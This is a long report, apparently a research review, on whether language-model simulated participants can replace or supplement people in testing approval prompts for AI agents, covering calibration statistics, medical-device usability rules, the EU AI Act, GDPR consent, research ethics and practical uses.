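2. It has the model predict each of those answers without access to them. Call the predictions *f*.
3. It has the model make the same kind of prediction for *N* further cases from the same population, for which it has no human answers.
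4. It combines the three averages:

estimate = mean of *Y* + *w* × (mean of *f* over the *N* further cases − mean of *f* over the *n* human cases)

Suppose that under design A, 62% of 400 people approve a harmful request. The model predicts approval for 23% of the same people and for 20% of 10,000 further cases. It badly underestimates how often people approve, but the three-point gap between its two figures suggests that the 400 people happen to include slightly too many who are likely to approve. With *w* at 0.35, the team lowers its estimate by 0.35 × 3, or about one point, to 61%.

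The model's bias cancels in the gap between the two simulated averages because it affects both equally. If the model had predicted approval rates 40 points higher throughout, the averages would have been 63% and 60%, and the gap would still be three points. If the people and the further cases come from the same population, the gap averages zero over repeated studies, so multiplying it by a fixed weight adds no bias.

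The weight *w* controls how much the gap counts. At 0 the team ignores the simulation, and at 1 it applies the whole gap. The most precise estimate comes from

*w* = *r* × (*s*_Y / *s*_f) × *N* / (*N* + *n*),

where *r* is the correlation between simulated and human answers, and *s*_Y and *s*_f are their standard deviations. Too large a weight does harm. If *r* is 0.3 and the simulated answers vary as much as the human ones, a weight of 1 would make the result of the 400-person study only as precise as a study of 278 people without any simulation.

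At the best weight, the estimate is as precise as one from

*n* / (1 − *r*² × *N* / (*N* + *n*))

human answers alone. This number is the effective sample size. The table gives it for 400 human answers and 10,000 further simulated ones.

| Correlation *r* | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 404 |
| 0.3 | 438 |
| 0.5 | 527 |
| 0.7 | 756 |
| 0.9 | 1,809 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the 10,000 simulated answers provide about as much information as 40 people would. Increasing the number of simulated answers to a million would add the equivalent of fewer than two more people. At a correlation of 0.7, the 10,000 answers are equivalent to about 360 people, so improving the correlation helps far more than simulating more answers.

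The further cases also have to be new. Running the model 25 more times on the same 400 people makes its predictions for them steadier but adds no information about anybody else. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, used the American Community Survey, which describes more than three million people in each of the years they chose. A company testing an approval prompt would need similar descriptions of its users and the requests they face.

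### Correcting each design separately

The team compares two approval prompts by applying the formula to each design and subtracting one estimate from the other. The figures below are invented. Each design has its own 400 people, assigned at random, and 10,000 further cases. The correlation is 0.3 under both designs, so a weight of 0.35 is close to the best for each.

| Share approving a harmful request | Design A | Design B | Difference |
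|---|---|---|---|
| 400 people | 62% | 29% | 33 points |
| Simulation of the same 400 people | 23% | 14% | 9 points |
| Simulation of 10,000 further cases | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
| Calibrated estimate | 61.0% | 29.4% | 31.6 points |

The simulation alone would have suggested that design B makes little difference. The calibrated estimate stays close to the human result even though the model is wrong about both designs and about the difference between them. But it is only slightly more precise, with a 95% margin of error of 6.2 points instead of 6.5.

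*Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) recommends a separate weight for each design when the model predicts people better under one than the other. The software can also use predictions of how each further case would respond to both designs. This often gives a more precise estimate of the difference between the designs, because a persona that tends to approve under A usually also tends to approve under B.

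The team needs to test design B on people as well as design A. Without human answers to B, the formula has no starting point for B, and the team cannot detect that the model's error differs between the designs. In the example, the simulation of the 400 people who used A was 39 points too low. Adding 39 points to the 15% that the model predicts for B gives 54%, but only 29% of people actually approved. The estimated benefit of B would be eight points instead of 33.

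Correcting the prediction for one question with the known error on another can improve it if the correlation between the two errors is high enough. Bang and colleagues show that when the errors are equally large and have a correlation of ρ, this correction multiplies the average squared error by 2(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.8, the squared error falls to 40% of its original value, but if ρ is below 0.5, the correction makes the prediction worse. To estimate ρ for a new kind of prompt, a team needs human answers to several prompts of that kind.

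Human results for a whole population can make a model much better at predicting a subgroup's answers to the same question. On political polls, Bang and colleagues found that the best model's predictions for a subgroup were as accurate as a random sample of 27 of its members. When the model also had the result for the whole population, its predictions were as accurate as a sample of 163. A team that had tested design B on users in general might therefore get a fair first estimate for older users, but it would still have needed human participants for the original test.

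### What studies have saved

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) developed this approach in *The Mixed Subjects Design* for studies that mix human and simulated participants. According to Hullman and colleagues, the paper combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The effective sample size rose to at most 11,275, so about 78 simulated decisions added as much information as one human decision. In the formula above, that gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35.

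Other studies have found similar or smaller gains.

| Study | Human data | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Broska and colleagues | 10,000 decisions in moral dilemmas | up to 13% |
| *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) | 100 answers from each of two large surveys | up to 14% |
| Wei and Zhu | 83 questions from two US surveys | 2.6% to 2.8% on average |
| Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* | 12 behavioural experiments | up to 7.2% |

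Wei and Zhu also made predictions with ordinary statistical models trained on earlier rounds of the same surveys, and these gained 7.5% on opinion questions and 12.2% on health questions. A language model is more useful when a question is new. On one health question, GPT-5-mini predicted answers about as well as a statistical model trained on data from 1,000 people. But even the better predictors gained little, which suggests that much of what people answer can't be predicted from their demographics.

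The study by Wang and colleagues is the most relevant to comparing designs because it measured treatment effects. It compared the Twin-2K-500 digital twins with their human counterparts in twelve experiments. For a treatment effect, the relevant correlation is the one within each condition. If people and their twins all approve less under design B, that shared drop doesn't help predict which people will approve under B.

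The median correlation within conditions was 0.028. The highest was 0.260, which gives the 7.2% figure if the supply of further twins is unlimited. In ten of the twelve experiments, the correlation was below 0.1, so the twins could have reduced the variance of the estimate by less than 1%.

Twins that reproduced an effect well were not necessarily useful for calibration. In an experiment on framing, where the same choice is worded in two ways, the human effect was 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' effect was 0.94. The correlation was only 0.003, so the twins could barely reduce the number of human participants needed. In the experiment with the highest correlation, the twins' effect went in the wrong direction. A designer therefore can't judge a simulation's value for calibration from how well it reproduced earlier effects.

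Wang and colleagues also tested whether twins could make up for the missing participants in a study that had recruited only 90% of its planned number. This requires a correlation of at least √0.1, or about 0.32, which none of the experiments reached. In 500 trial runs of each experiment at its original size, the twins never made up the shortfall.

The released twins used GPT-4.1-mini, an older model. Wang and colleagues therefore tried six models, including GPT-5.4, on a study of how American partisans think the other party sees them. They chose this study because party membership, which the models had as input, should help predict the answers. The best model reduced the variance by only 6.9%, even when they set the weight using the complete human sample.

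Nobody appears to have measured this correlation for approval prompts. The permission system built by Wu and colleagues, which had a record of each person's earlier decisions, gives some reason for optimism. Its error rates imply a correlation of about 0.67 between predicted and actual answers, which would make 400 human answers as informative as about 700. These figures are probably too high, because the calculation leaves out people who wanted the assistant to ask next time, and part of the correlation comes from some kinds of data being easier to share than others. Still, a company with records of its users' past approvals might save more than these studies did.

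Even when predictions are accurate, most of the budget is best spent on human participants. In a worked example with invented data, van Loon and Kanopka assume that a human answer costs $5, a prediction costs one cent, and the two correlate at roughly 0.6 to 0.8. With $5,000, the best split is $4,850 for 970 people and $150 for predictions. This gives about the same precision as a study of 1,900 people.

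### Rare mistakes

Calibration helps least with rare mistakes, which may be the ones a safety team cares about most. Suppose 1,000 people use an approval prompt and ten of them approve a request that deletes a company's backups. The model predicts that 50 people will approve it, including five of the ten who do. The people it picks out are ten times as likely as average to make the mistake, but the correlation between its predictions and the human answers is only 0.21. Adding its predictions for 10,000 further cases to the 1,000 human answers would give an estimate about as precise as one from 1,040 human answers alone.

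The human result alone puts the true rate between roughly 0.5% and 1.8%, and testing forty more people would hardly narrow that range. If nobody in a sample of 300 had made the mistake, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, and the team would have no example of the mistake to check the model's predictions against.

A model that never makes the mistake can't help. If it always refuses the request, its two averages are both zero, and so is the correction. In one of the twelve experiments that Wang and colleagues examined, the twins all gave the same answer within each condition, so they couldn't reduce the number of human participants needed. Simulated reviewers that catch every harmful request would have the same problem.

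### When the correction fails

The guarantee covers only the population the human sample represents. If the 400 people are hired testers with no files of their own to lose, calibration gives a more precise estimate of how hired testers behave but doesn't show what developers do on their own projects. Wei and Zhu note that calibration also doesn't correct for people a survey misses or who decline to answer. A study of approval prompts could easily miss users who have turned the prompts off.

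The further cases must also come from that population. Suppose a model writes the 10,000 personas and makes them more cautious than the real participants, which lowers the simulated approval rate by five percentage points. With a weight of 0.35, the estimate falls by 1.75 points. Adding more personas of the same kind would make the estimate look more precise without reducing this error.

A team can avoid this problem by not adding further cases. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) uses predictions for the trial's own participants to adjust for chance differences between the groups. If design B happened to get more of the people who the model predicted would approve, the adjustment accounts for this. The method still needs people in both groups, and it helps only to the extent that the predictions are informative.

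Tuning the simulation on the same people causes a different problem. Suppose a team rewrites its instructions to the model until simulated approvals among the 400 people reach 60%, close to the human 62%. Simulated approvals among the further cases reach only 50%, because some of the changes fit quirks of those 400 people. The formula then corrects for the ten-point gap as if it were a chance difference between the groups, which wrongly lowers the estimate by 3.5 points.

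The usual remedy is to tune the simulation on some people's answers and calibrate on others', but this can give a less precise estimate than using no simulation at all. If the team uses 200 of its 400 people for tuning and thereby raises the correlation to 0.7, the remaining 200 give about as much precision as 385 people would without simulation, which is less than the team would get from using all 400 answers directly. Wang and colleagues recommend counting the people used for tuning as part of the human data a study requires. Tuning on people from an earlier study avoids most of this loss, as long as their answers are still relevant to the new design.

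Small samples also cause difficulty, because the team has to estimate both the correction and the best weight from them. Wei and Zhu warn that corrections become unstable and confidence intervals unreliable when there are few independent participants. In the approval study by Hossain and colleagues, 20 people made 240 decisions with each interface. Treating these as answers from 240 separate people would make the estimate of the model's errors look more precise than it is. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a team with enough human answers to estimate the model's bias reliably would be just as satisfied using those answers alone.

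## Do laws, standards and research ethics let a simulated test count?

A team satisfied with its simulated test may still have to convince a regulator, a customer or a journal. Approval prompts for AI agents are new, and few rules cover how to show that one works. Medical devices offer the best precedent, because a confusing screen can lead a nurse to give the wrong dose. Device regulators have worked out in detail what counts as evidence that people can use a device safely.

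### Two kinds of test for a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), it recommends that manufacturers test a device's user interface during design and again at the end. The FDA calls the earlier tests formative evaluations and the final one human factors validation testing.

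A formative evaluation looks for faults while they are still cheap to fix, and it can be small. *Enhancing the Usability of Patient Monitoring Devices in Intensive Care Units* explains that a test with six people has about an 82% chance of exposing a fault that affects one user in four. The validation test has stricter rules because it has to show that the intended users can operate the finished device without serious errors.

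| | Formative evaluation | Validation test |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Mock-up or prototype | Final version |
| Participants | As many as the question needs | At least 15 from each distinct group of users |
| The company's own employees | May take part | Excluded, with rare exceptions |
| Thinking aloud | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Tasks | Whatever the designers want to explore | Every task in which an error could cause serious harm |

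Most of these rules are meant to prevent overly favorable results. Employees may already know the device, and people don't normally describe each step aloud as they use it. The FDA also recommends a gap between training and testing, since people forget what they have learned, and wants the test to include distractions if they could affect real use. It warns that even a formative evaluation can mislead if participants are "unrealistically well trained, capable, or careful", as many simulated participants are.

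The FDA's 2016 guidance defines a user as a person, so a language model can't be one of the 15 participants. The FDA also expects participants to live in the United States, because clinical practice, units and language differ elsewhere. A manufacturer that needs a special justification for testing nurses in Canada would need a much stronger one for testing simulated nurses. The guidance isn't binding, though, and a manufacturer may propose another approach that meets the legal requirements.

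Simulated participants could be used earlier in the process. The FDA also recommends analyses that involve no users, such as having a specialist compare the interface with accepted design principles. Using a simulated participant to find missing information serves a similar purpose. In what the FDA calls "simulated-use testing", by contrast, a real person uses the device under artificial conditions, for example on a manikin.

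A test with fifteen people can't show that an error is rare. An error that one user in ten makes has a 79% chance of appearing in the test, but an error that one in a hundred makes has only a 14% chance. The FDA asks manufacturers to find the cause of each error and to fix any that could do serious harm and that a better design could prevent. It doesn't ask them to estimate an error rate.

This standard would probably be hard to meet even with the best of the four approval prompts Hossain and colleagues tested, because people using it still approved 24.2% of harmful requests. If those approvals could cause serious harm, a device manufacturer would have to show that no practical change would reduce them further and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The FDA also prefers removing a hazard to warning about it, and ranks instructions and training last. In the invoice example, software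 that stops the agent from attaching raw invoice rows would therefore be better than design B's warning.

### Have regulators said anything about simulated users?

The FDA revised its human factors guidance for medical devices in August 2026. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), most of the changes are to terminology, and the FDA still expects validation with representative users from each distinct group.

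Separate guidance from May 2026 covers which test results a manufacturer has to submit. Lenz (2026) explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* that the decision can depend on how complex the interface is, how people have used it, and whether existing safeguards are adequate. The FDA gave two examples at a town hall on *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). A simple blood lancet similar to those already on the market needs no new validation data. An infusion pump that switches from a monochrome screen to a colour touchscreen needs new data because the change affects tasks in which errors could cause serious harm.

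The FDA does not appear to have issued any statement on AI-simulated participants. The closest established practice is to have other people stand in for the intended users. *Substituting Proxy Participants for Actual Intended Users in Human Factors Validation Testing* (Min, 2025) discusses when manufacturers may do this because the intended users are extremely hard to find.

The international standard IEC 62366-1 is more flexible. According to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for medical device companies, it does not strictly require a usability test with people for the final evaluation. A manufacturer may use another method if it can justify the choice and produce objective evidence that people can use the interface safely. The standard therefore does not rule out a simulated test in principle, but the test would be difficult to justify because language models are not the intended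 users and may think and act differently. The Johner Institute raises the same objection to inspection by experts, which it considers more suitable for formative evaluation.

Guidance on applying the standard to devices that contain AI is being prepared. Its scope, as described in BSI's *Guidance on the application of usability engineering to medical devices*, covers risks in using such devices but doesn't mention simulated users. The guidance will contain no requirements.

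Invented users can already support certification in a more limited way. In *Accelerating digital innovation in clinical neuropsychology*, five experts created profiles of dummy users, with test scores based on published data, for a platform that assesses people with suspected mild cognitive impairment. The developers used these profiles to check that the software worked as intended before any patient used it. This check provides evidence about the software's calculations, but patients might still find the screens confusing.

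A medical study also gives reason for caution about simulated users. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios, named possible conditions and decided how urgently to seek care. Three chatbots working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than people who used whatever they normally would at home, such as a web search. One reason was that people left out necessary information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers examined, the person's first message gave only part of it.

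Bean and colleagues then repeated the study with a language model playing each person. The chatbots did better with these simulated users than with real ones, and the two sets of results correlated only weakly. A company that had tested only on simulated patients would have been far too confident in its product. The chatbots, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old, and newer models might simulate patients better. Bean and colleagues recommend systematic testing with people before any public release in healthcare.

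### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. Many uses in hiring, education and access to essential services are high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants would probably be high-risk, but one that emails invoices usually would not.

Where appropriate, the design must enable overseers to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. It must also enable them to stay aware that they may rely too much on the output, a tendency called automation bias.

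Being aware of automation bias is weak protection against it, since some practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* knew they had become less careful. A simulated overseer could explain the bias perfectly, but that wouldn't show whether a tired recruiter would question the system's fiftieth recommendation. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a better test would measure how often recruiters catch wrong recommendations.

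The Act doesn't specify such a test. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds set in advance, but neither it nor Article 14 says that tests of oversight must involve human participants. Davis, Forton and Henry (2026), who advise device manufacturers, note that the Act refers to human factors less explicitly than the FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. A provider could therefore include simulated tests in its evidence, though Article 14 is about the people who oversee the system.

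Technical standards are supposed to supply more detail, and the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules partly because those standards were delayed. The resulting amendment, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, most of the high-risk obligations will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems built into regulated products.

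Broader guidance on agents is also at an early stage. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), includes human oversight and legibility among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, but notes that the evidence and practices behind these principles vary considerably in maturity.

### What a simulated "yes" means for consent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to process personal data on several legal grounds, including consent. Valid consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The person must clearly signal agreement through an action, so silence or a pre-ticked box isn't enough. A written request must be easy to understand and separate from other matters, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The company must be able to show that the person consented.

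Not every click on "allow" is consent in this sense. A user who approves sending report.csv to the auditor authorises the agent's action. If the file contains personal details of people who work for the suppliers, the user can't consent on their behalf. However, a dialog that asks the user to let a company analyse the user's own mailbox might be a request for consent under the GDPR.

Simulated participants can help check whether such a dialog is understandable. A designer could show them the text and ask who will receive the data, for what purpose, and how to withdraw. If many answer wrongly, the text is probably vague or incomplete. A perfect score is weaker evidence that people will understand the text, because a language model may understand legal wording that confuses most people.

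A simulated participant's "yes" expresses nobody's wishes, so it can't serve as anyone's consent. It also can't show that real users were informed. A study with people measures what some real people noticed and understood, so it shows that a consent dialog can inform people like them, though not that it informed a particular customer.

In their guidance on transparency, European privacy regulators suggest that companies unsure whether people will understand a notice can test it with user panels or check its readability. In their 2020 guidelines on consent, the regulators warn that people who receive too many consent requests stop reading them. A simulated participant could help check readability, but a simulation of a single request can't show whether people would stop reading after many.

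### Sparing people or leaving them out

The main ethical argument for simulation is that it spares people unpleasant or deceptive tests. A researcher testing whether people notice a dangerous command can't tell them to expect one. Anthropic's experiment and *SusBench* both relied on this kind of concealment.

Simulation also lets a team consider more designs. *Independently testing prosocial interventions*, a paper on ways to test changes to social media, suggests that simulated platforms could help find promising designs, which researchers could then test with people. If simulation screens out the worst designs, fewer participants have to use them.

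However, sparing participants doesn't always put fewer people at risk. Researchers can make many deceptive tests harmless, as in Anthropic's experiment, and explain them afterwards. If a company skips the human study and its prompt fails, the failure harms users who never agreed to take part in a test. The argument for simulation is stronger when a realistic test would cause harm, such as by making people believe that someone is threatening them.

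Simulation may also misrepresent the people it replaces. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson argue this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025), which compares four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. They point out that training text rarely identifies its author, so a model told to answer as a blind person may repeat what sighted people write about blindness. Models also tend to make members of a group too similar, as in the survey studies.

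For an oversight interface, such errors could leave some users with less protection. Suppose a team tests an approval prompt on simulated blind users, and the model reads the prompt's text directly. The test would miss a warning that a screen reader skips or reads out only after the Allow button. For medical devices, the FDA's approach is to include the people concerned in testing. For example, because diabetes can damage eyesight, it recommends that tests of diabetes devices include people with impaired eyesight.

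Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson object mainly to using models to replace participants whose identity matters to the task. They are more open to using models to supplement human participants, for instance in pilot studies, and they suggest ways to reduce the harms.

Even an accurate simulation would leave the affected people out of decisions about their own protection. A human participant can say that a prompt uses the wrong words for her job, or that the agent shouldn't have access to her mailbox. The FDA notes that participants in validation tests often suggest changes to the design. A model can suggest changes too, but if it replaces users in the test, they have no part in deciding what the problem is.

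This argument has limits, because participants in an ordinary usability study don't have much power either. The company chooses the questions and can ignore the answers. It also matters what the simulation replaces. A small team that would otherwise have tested nothing may make its prompt safer by using simulated participants. But a large company that cancels a planned human study loses a chance to hear from its users.

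### What researchers should disclose

Research guidelines do not forbid the use of models as participants, but they do ask for a good deal of disclosure. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, revised most recently in June 2026, treat "LLMs as Subjects" as one of seven types of study. Their eight guidelines ask researchers to:

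- declare that they used a language model and what role it played
- report the model's version, settings and any customisation
- document the prompts and the rest of the system
- report logs of the sessions
- use suitable baselines, benchmarks and measures
- include an open model as a baseline
- validate the model's output against human judgement
- explain the study's limitations and what they did about them.

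Some of these are required and others are recommended, depending on the type of study. For a simulated test of an approval prompt, full disclosure would include the personas, the exact form in which the model received the screen, and how it recorded its decision.

These details matter because other researchers often can't repeat the work without them. Baltes and colleagues describe a review of 85 papers from two software engineering conferences. Eighteen of them reported work with OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five of the 18 sets of materials were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results. Commercial models can also change while keeping the same version name. In one study, changing only a prompt's formatting shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

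According to Baltes and colleagues, the guidelines by Navarro and colleagues for human-computer interaction research would require less detail. They would let authors disclose prompts selectively, depending on how central each one is to the paper's claims. This would make little difference for studies with simulated participants, where the prompts are central because the persona and instructions largely determine what the participant does. The 2026 authorship policy of the Association for Computing Machinery, a major publisher of computing research, also requires authors to disclose AI used in the research itself.

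The request to validate against human judgement doesn't specify whose judgement. Touir and colleagues compared their tool's findings with those of 12 usability experts, who agreed well with one another. They propose the tool as a first filter to supplement expert evaluation, and the comparison supports that use. But no ordinary users took part, so the study can't show whether users would have had the same problems. Similarly, a paper on approval prompts could report that its simulated participants agreed closely with security experts, even if the prompt's actual users would approve far more harmful requests than the experts would.

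## Which design decisions can simulated participants support?

Design decisions range from those that hardly depend on whether simulated participants resemble real people to those that depend almost entirely on it. The table lists six uses, starting with the one that relies least on the simulation.

| Use | What has to be true | Evidence to have first |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that a study's instructions and logging work | Simulated participants reach every screen | Logs that match what they did |
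| Finding ambiguous wording | The text really has a second meaning | A team member rereads it and agrees |
| Listing possible misunderstandings | Some of the listed problems are real | Someone confirms each one on the working screen |
| Discarding weak designs | Bad designs also do badly in simulation | Past human tests in which the simulation picked out the losers |
| Ranking the rest | The simulated order matches people's | Past human tests of designs this similar, and the same order across models and personas |
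| Estimating a catch rate | The rate itself matches people's | A human study of this prompt |

### Rehearsing the study

*UXAGENT* presents its simulated users mainly as a way to rehearse a study before running it with people. Human participants are scarce, and a team that finds a flaw halfway through its study has wasted some of them. For example, a team comparing the two prompts for emailing report.csv could first have one simulated participant approve everything and another refuse everything, then check that the logs show approval rates of 100% and 0%.

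A rehearsal can also catch instructions shown to the wrong group. In the simulated-day study, Yan gave each of the three groups different instructions. If the software had shown one group another group's instructions, the comparison would have been invalid.

Simulated participants' answers sometimes reveal a fault in the questionnaire or the simulation. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports twelve simulated studies for industry partners. In one, 900 personas representing people in India answered a health questionnaire, and the scoring rules classified all 212 with complete answers as not taking their medication properly. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking the questionnaire and the simulation before believing that result. In another study, all 584 workplace questionnaires came back in a valid format, but a check of 192 answers found five that clearly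 contradicted their accompanying explanations.

### Wording with more than one meaning

*UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated participants to find ambiguous questions in a draft study. Typically, 50 personas answer the draft one question at a time, using a model whose reasoning can be inspected. A second model compares the personas' reasoning and reports possible flaws. The researcher decides which flaws to act on, and a third step rewrites the affected questions.

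For example, one survey asked how often people had come across AI-generated content in the past 30 days. A persona who knew little about AI answered "Rarely", and one who knew a lot answered "Often" because it expected to be good at spotting such content. Both had answered a question about their ability to recognise AI content, which the survey wasn't meant to measure.

Hazra and colleagues argue that the personas don't need to be realistic for this purpose, because a question with four incompatible meanings is defective no matter who finds them. The researcher can reread the question to check that it has those meanings.

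The paper compared the method with two alternatives on a 112-question survey. In the first, six people were paid $25 each to take the survey and were asked to criticise it. In the second, Claude Opus 4.6 criticised it without simulated participants. Four of the paper's authors rated every criticism from 0 to 3.

| Source of criticism | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Simulated participants and critic | 2.44 |
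| Model without simulation | 2.31 |
| Paid pilot participants | 1.53 |

The simulation found 49 serious or moderately serious flaws that the model alone missed, and the model alone found 11 that the simulation missed. However, the authors were rating their own system, and the two AI methods did not differ significantly in average quality. The simulation also produced more criticisms (82 compared with 34) and used a newer model as its critic, so some of the extra flaws may have come from a longer search by a better model rather than from the personas.

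Twelve researchers then tried the system on their own studies. They rated 440 criticisms, lowering the critic's severity rating for 199 and raising it for 51, so the critic evidently overstates severity. They kept 58% of the criticisms for the revision. Sorting the criticisms also takes time. Of the eleven researchers who answered, five said they had spent longer than they would have reviewing the study themselves, and four said they had spent less time.

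Fieldwork had also exposed some of the flaws. One researcher was surveying women in Ethiopia about digital finance. A simulated participant said it owned no phone, but was later asked whether "that phone" had an active SIM card. It chose "No" because no answer fitted. The researcher's team had recently found and fixed similar problems in the field.

The same researcher found that some of the simulated reasoning relied on assumptions that were wrong for her field site. Another complained of "a very 1980s archetype of an Indian population" but thought the criticisms were accurate. This supports the claim that an unrealistic persona can reveal a real flaw. The wrong assumptions also mean that the method may miss misunderstandings that arise only from circumstances the model has no information about.

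An approval prompt can be ambiguous in the same way. Hossain and colleagues' interface warns that "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows". A file of summary totals is also built from raw invoice rows, so one user might think the file contains the rows, while another might think the agent only added them up. If simulated participants disagree in this way, the designer can change the sentence to "This file contains 412 raw invoice rows", as long as the software can confirm that it does. Hazra and colleagues suggest extending their method to interfaces but have not tested it there.

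### Lists of possible problems

A model can also inspect a screen against a list of usability principles, as experts do. In *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025), the model found 73% of the usability problems in a rental app and 77% in a language-learning app, while five experts together found 57% and 63%. The model also produced more false positives than the experts.

A model's usability reports can include serious faults that don't exist. In *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?* (2025), researchers rejected 27 of the model's reports as false. One was that the system lacked action confirmations, which the researchers found when they tried it. A missing confirmation would be a serious fault in an agent that sends files, but anyone can check for one in a minute.

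A designer can use a list of confirmed problems to decide what to fix, but the list doesn't show how many users would run into each one or which problems the model failed to detect.

### Discarding weak designs

A team with 20 drafts may want to drop the worst before testing any on people. In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the results of 40 past marketing tests by having 935 personas, built from real shopping records, rate pictures of the designs. How often the simulation got the direction right depended on whether each persona saw the designs together.

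| How personas rated the designs | Tests of clicks | Tests of subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 75% | 80% |
| One at a time | 40% | 45% |

With only 20 tests of each kind, the true rate behind the 75% could easily be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Benomar and colleagues also excluded past tests with unclear results, and they chose the side-by-side format using the same 40 tests. With that format, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model, averaged 78% over all 40 tests, compared with 70% for Claude Haiku and 60% for Claude Opus.

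Even if simulated participants pick the better design 75% to 80% of the time, a team that always dropped the losing design would drop the better one in about one of every four or five comparisons. Benomar and colleagues, who work at Amazon, propose using the method to filter out clearly inferior designs. They trust it least when the real effect is close to zero. A team could reasonably discard a draft that loses by a wide margin with every model the team tries, or one with a fault that someone has confirmed.

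Side-by-side ratings raise a further problem for approval prompts. A persona that sees both prompts for report.csv will notice that only one mentions raw invoice rows, and will probably rate that one higher. A user sees only one prompt, in the middle of other work, and may skip the sentence about invoice rows. The designer wants to know which prompt makes people refuse the email, but the ratings only measure which one looks better in a comparison.

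### Ranking the rest

Once the weak designs are eliminated, the rest are more alike, so a small change to the simulation can reorder them. In one of their studies, Zhu and colleagues tested something fairly close to a consent decision. They had 400 simulated clients of an accounting firm read four versions of a contract and counted how many would sign it as written or with minor changes.

With personas, GPT-5.6-Sol accepted the contract with new payment and liability terms 17.25 percentage points more often than the contract with only new liability terms. Without personas, it accepted the first contract 15.50 points less often than the second, so the firm would have chosen a different contract. Zhu and colleagues note that they also assembled the two prompts differently, so removing the personas may not fully explain the reversal.

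The choice of model can matter as much. In a study of a car assistant, simulated drivers either volunteered their preferences or waited for the assistant to ask. When drivers who wanted to avoid tolls added a breakfast stop, volunteering raised the rate at which the assistant respected their preferences by 4 points with one model and 14 with another, but lowered it by 36 with the third. In a study of inspection services, two models playing the same customers chose the same price step only 27% of the time.

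Other results were the same for all three models tested, such as the preference for the contract that changed both terms over the one that changed only liability. But models can make the same error, as they often did on survey questions, so matching results don't show that people would respond the same way.

None of the twelve studies compared simulated answers with answers from people. Some used real data to choose personas. The Indian study used census and health surveys, and a study of a company's website used visitor records. These sources make the mix of personas more realistic but don't show that the personas answer as the people they represent would. Zhu and colleagues describe their results as hypotheses to test later with people, and the evidence supports no more than that.

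### Estimating a catch rate

Estimating a catch rate means predicting what people will do, so simulated participants must do more than rank designs correctly. The 75-point gap between Anthropic's classifier and its human testers shows how large the error could be if a simulated reviewer catches as much as the classifier. A human sample can correct a simulated rate, but the corrected estimate then depends mainly on that sample.

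### When a simulated failure is informative

Testing prompts on models may be useful even if models are more careful than people. If an attentive, well-informed reader misses a problem, a tired one will probably miss it too. A simulated failure would then be good evidence against a design, though a simulated pass would be only weak evidence for it.

The results of Anthropic's experiment fit this argument. Testers refused only 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. The classifier wasn't simulating a user, but if a simulated reviewer that reads as carefully misses a problem, that should also be evidence that people will miss it.

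The argument requires a model that is at least as attentive and informed as the user. It doesn't apply to a persona instructed to be hasty, because the persona's failure may only show that it followed its instructions. It also doesn't hold when the model misreads the screen or lacks information the user has.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*, show that an agent's failure to read the screen can be misleading about how usable an interface is for people. They built pairs of interfaces with the same functions. One followed ordinary usability principles, and the other added features to help agents, such as larger buttons and explicit controls in place of dragging. Three agents completed 12% to 21% of tasks on the ordinary versions and 54% to 61% on the versions with all the additions. People who compared screenshots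 of the two versions mostly rated them equally usable.

Those people didn't carry out the tasks, so they may have missed some difficulties. Still, the agents' failures on the ordinary interfaces were poor evidence that people would fail. An agent that works from screenshots can fail when icons have no labels or when feedback appears only on hover. A warning that fades after two seconds might also fail a simulated test because the agent missed it, even if most people would see it.

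A team therefore has to find out why each failure happened. *ARIA* (2026) describes agents that test the screens in cars. Four of the eight failed tests failed because the testing software could not perform some gestures or capture brief changes on the screen. But a model had trouble with one gesture because it required a particular movement that the screen didn't explain, and a driver could have struggled with it too.

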